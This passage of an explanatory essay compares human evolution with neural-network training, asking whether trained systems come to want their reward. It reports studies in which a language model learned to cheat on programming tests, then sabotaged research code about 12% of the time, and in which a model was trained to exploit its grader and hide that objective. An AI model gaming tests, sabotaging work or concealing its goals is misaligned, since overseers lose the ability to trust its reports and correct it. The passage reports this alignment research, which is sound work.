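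Modern contraception is only a few generations old, and selection is still acting on people. If a heritable desire for more children spreads, the human mismatch may shrink, just as a wolf population slowly follows a moving optimum. By contrast, engineers usually stop training a network before they release it, so a mismatch that appears afterwards will last until they train it again.

Alex Turner argued in 2022 that reward in reinforcement learning is a signal that changes a network by strengthening whatever led to the rewarded action, and that there is no general reason for the network to end up wanting the reward itself. He therefore questions whether a mismatch should surprise anyone. On his view, it is more useful to ask which desires a given pattern of rewards produces than to expect a system to adopt its training measure as a goal. This undercuts the idea that humans failed at something,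 but it is consistent with the mismatch claim, since it also separates what a process selects on from what the product wants.

The computed loss helps the mismatch claim because it defines X exactly, but it weakens the rate claim because it is one of several large differences between SGD and selection.

### Evidence from trained networks

Researchers can vary how they train a neural network and observe the result, which nobody can do with human evolution. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, an AI company, reported an experiment of this kind in 2025. They gave a language model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, such as making a test program report success, and then trained it with rewards on real tasks where cheating was possible. The model learned to cheat. It also began to behave badly in unrelated situations, and when they asked it to work on the code for their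 research, it tried to sabotage the work about 12% of the time.

They then changed only the training instructions, presenting the cheating as acceptable. The model still learned to cheat, but the wider bad behaviour largely disappeared. The reward favoured the same actions in both versions, so the reward alone did not determine what else the model learned. The comparison with human evolution could suggest such a result but could not establish it, because no second human lineage evolved under the same pressure with one condition changed.

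Researchers can also test whether they can discover a system's objective. In another 2025 study from Anthropic, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to exploit flaws in the program that scored its answers, and to hide that it was doing so. They then asked four teams to work out what was wrong. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found the hidden objective, but the fourth, which could only use the model as an ordinary customer would, did not. To compare what humans want with what selection favoured, we can only question and observe people and reconstruct the selection from indirect evidence.

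Repeated training runs can give an actual rate, at least for a particular model and training method, but that rate may not apply to much more capable systems. The human case has an advantage only in this respect, because it involves a general intelligence that transformed its own surroundings, although it is a single case that nobody can rerun.
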